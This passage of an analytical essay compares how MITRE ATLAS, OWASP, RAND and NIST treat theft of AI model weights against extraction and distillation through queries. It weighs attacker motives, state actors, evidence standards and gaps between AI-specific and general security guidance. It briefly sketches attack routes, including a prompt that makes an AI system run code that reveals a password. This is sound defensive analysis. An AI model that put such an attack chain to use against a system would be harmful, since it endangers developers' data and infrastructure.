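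The *AI Exchange* is a better test because it comes from the same organisation as the top-ten lists but also addresses people who train models. OWASP's *Input threats* points readers to defences against leaked weights as well as theft through queries. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends encryption, virus scanning on engineers' machines and screening of development staff to prevent leaks during development. OWASP's volunteers evidently cover weights and insiders when readers might need it. The comparison isn't perfect, since the *AI Exchange* is also much longer and has room for threats that a top ten would leave out.

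### What the victim stands to lose

A developer can lose customers to any good copy of its model, including an imitation. But an imitation may lack the original's dangerous capabilities, so a government concerned about those should worry most about the original weights. On this explanation, MITRE and OWASP were thinking of commercial losses, while RAND was thinking of hostile actors obtaining an unrestricted frontier model.

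RAND's stated motives partly fit this explanation. RAND wanted to protect intellectual property and, as models become more capable, national security. It warned that anyone who stole the weights could abuse them almost without restraint.

NIST offers some further support. Its attack taxonomy leaves out ordinary break-ins, but the first draft of its separate guidance on the misuse of powerful models made managing the risk of model theft one of its objectives, according to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). NIST describes that guidance as concerning "risks to public safety and national security".

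Fear of lost revenue, however, is a good reason to guard against both routes, so it doesn't explain the neglect of the weights file. A competitor with the original can undercut the developer at least as easily as one with an imitation. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers attackers who break into a live system and take the parameters from its memory or storage, and it gives a competitor as its example of a thief.

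The founders of ATLAS also had a different harm in mind. Microsoft reported in 2020 that attackers stole models to work out how to evade the originals, not for the models' own sake. Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks. Suppose a criminal wants to get payments past a bank's fraud detector. An imitation that makes the same mistakes is enough for practice, and querying the detector may be the easiest way to build one.

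This fear explains an emphasis on queries better than lost revenue does. It also fits the older ATLAS exercises on a spam filter and several translation services. It applies less well to chatbots, where the imitation is itself a product someone can sell.

MITRE's priorities soon broadened. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, an article about the matrix's change of name in spring 2021, opened by describing AI systems as valuable intellectual property. In it, Charles Clancy, a MITRE senior vice president, warned that adversaries could gain a "tremendous competitive advantage" by copying such systems cheaply. Most of the detail still concerned attacks through the model, so the change in the stated harm apparently had little effect on the emphasis.

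RAND also defined its subject to include "mimicry" and listed distillation as an attack vector. It could have left distillation out if it had cared only about the original model in hostile hands. Including it fits RAND's motives, because an imitation can damage a business and might keep some of the dangerous abilities. But then the harm that RAND feared can't be what made it concentrate on the file. That harm better explains why RAND's upper security levels are so severe, since few companies would pay for eight independent layers of defence just to protect their sales.

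### Customers, competitors and states

A customer can send queries, while an intelligence service can also bribe an engineer, tamper with a shipment of chips or place an agent on the staff. A list written with states in mind should therefore have far more to include about the developer's premises and people.

RAND set out to include states' top-priority operations, which it thought discussions of commercial security neglected. To show the scale of such work, it cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

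RAND's scores make it possible to test how much this mattered. RAND counts eight of the 38 vectors as likely infeasible for every class of attacker below OC4, the leading state-backed groups. Removing those eight gives a rough idea of the catalogue without states:

38 − 8 = 30 vectors

Parameter extraction is one of the eight, so distillation is the only query-based vector among the remaining 30. The other 29 still concern the file and its protections. RAND's emphasis would have been almost the same if it had considered only criminals, insiders and amateurs. States account for some of the most difficult vectors and for the two highest security levels.

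MITRE's example also weakens the link between concern about states and attention to break-ins. In Eidson's article, Clancy described AI as part of a competition between nation states, and another vice president, Doug Robbins, doubted that even large technology firms could match a state's resources. People at MITRE were thinking about states while ATLAS concentrated on attacks through the model. They may have seen those states more as economic rivals than as attackers who would break in to steal models.

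The distillation campaigns cause a similar problem. Even if China's government was only aware of them, as the American agencies think likely, it could still benefit from what its companies learn. It might reasonably leave distillation to those companies and use its spies to get what customers can't. An attacker's goal probably predicts the route better than whether the attacker is a state.

### What counts as evidence

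Microsoft limited the 2020 matrix to "known bad", and MITRE now accepts observed attacks, realistic demonstrations and some academic results. RAND also accepted expert testimony about undisclosed operations. This difference has a limited effect, because RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of its vectors and relied on testimony for only a few.

The kinds of victims each source included probably made more difference. RAND accepted a successful attack on any digital system as evidence, so a case of bribery in the navy could support an entry about bribing AI engineers. MITRE draws its case studies mainly from attacks that involve AI, which leaves it with much less material on bribery.

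Secret evidence also can't explain RAND's entry on parameter extraction, for which the main example is published research.

### Whether the division of labour is sound

#### The case for it

ATT&CK already describes many of the methods that a weight thief would use, and if MITRE copied them into ATLAS, it would have to maintain them in both places. MITRE calls the techniques in the two catalogues "complementary". OWASP similarly advises developers that they can add their training data, model parameters and technical documents to their existing security system.

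NIST has divided its work in the same way. It has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and it is separately adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including their model weights. This division lets specialists write about what they know, and security teams don't have to read the same advice about passwords in every document.

General security advice helps to keep intruders out but doesn't take advantage of the fact that weight files are very large and few people need to copy them. Hundreds of employees may need to search a customer database every day, but very few need to copy a 2-terabyte weights file, so a developer can strictly limit outgoing data and still let most people work. RAND based specific defences on this fact, whereas there is no particular reason to discuss the size of a model in a general catalogue of intrusion.

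The division also depends on someone finishing the guidance for AI developers. In a draft plan from January, NIST (2026) put security controls for developers fourth in its series, after an overview and volumes for organisations that use predictive or generative models. On its page about the developers' volume, NIST says that a mapping from its general controls to the most important model artifacts would help developers, but lists it as "resources pending". Under this plan, the organisations most likely to hold valuable weights would get their controls after many organisations that have no such weights.

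A supporter of the division could fairly answer that this is a delay rather than a flaw in the plan. Developers can use RAND's measures in the meantime.

#### The case that it leaves gaps

Microsoft found in 2020 that some real attacks combined conventional and machine-learning methods, while others used only one or the other. For example, an attacker could use a prompt to make an AI system run code that reveals a password, then use the password to reach the storage server. If one team uses ATLAS to protect the model and another uses ATT&CK to protect the network, each may assume that the other is responsible for the step in between.

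Vassilev and colleagues provide some support for this worry, even though they follow the division themselves. They cite studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that defenders should consider everything together, including suppliers, software, networks and storage.

Nobody has to rely on a single list. MITRE links ATLAS to ATT&CK, and OWASP's 2026 edition maps its risks to both. Frontier developers know about RAND's work, since eight of the experts RAND interviewed were senior security staff at such companies. The recent reviews that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 also used RAND's scale. ATLAS has only one sentence on conventional exfiltration, but that isn't what is holding back those companies' security.

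This answer is convincing for frontier developers but less so for smaller companies that also hold valuable weights. For example, a firm that fine-tunes an open model on years of its own engineering records and runs the result on a rented server might never open RAND's report, because it was written for frontier developers. The firm would learn mostly about excessive use from the OWASP top ten, and ATLAS would refer it to ATT&CK for most of the methods of stealing the weight file. The *AI Exchange* would suit the firm best because it covers all three places where the model could be stolen, but the firm would first have to look beyond the better-known top ten.

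RAND left general protection against misuse of a legitimate API outside its scope, and its scores for distillation now look too low. A developer that ranked its defences by those scores could guard the weights very well and still lose much of their commercial value to customers who use the model's answers to train their own.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how much protection RAND recommends. Its SL3 measures already include looking for distillation across many accounts at once.

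Some of the remaining gaps would take little work to close, and the lists could still concentrate on different routes. MITRE could refer readers of its one-sentence entry on conventional exfiltration to RAND's measures for protecting weights. It could also link ATLAS to the knowledge base on insider threats that its Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes.
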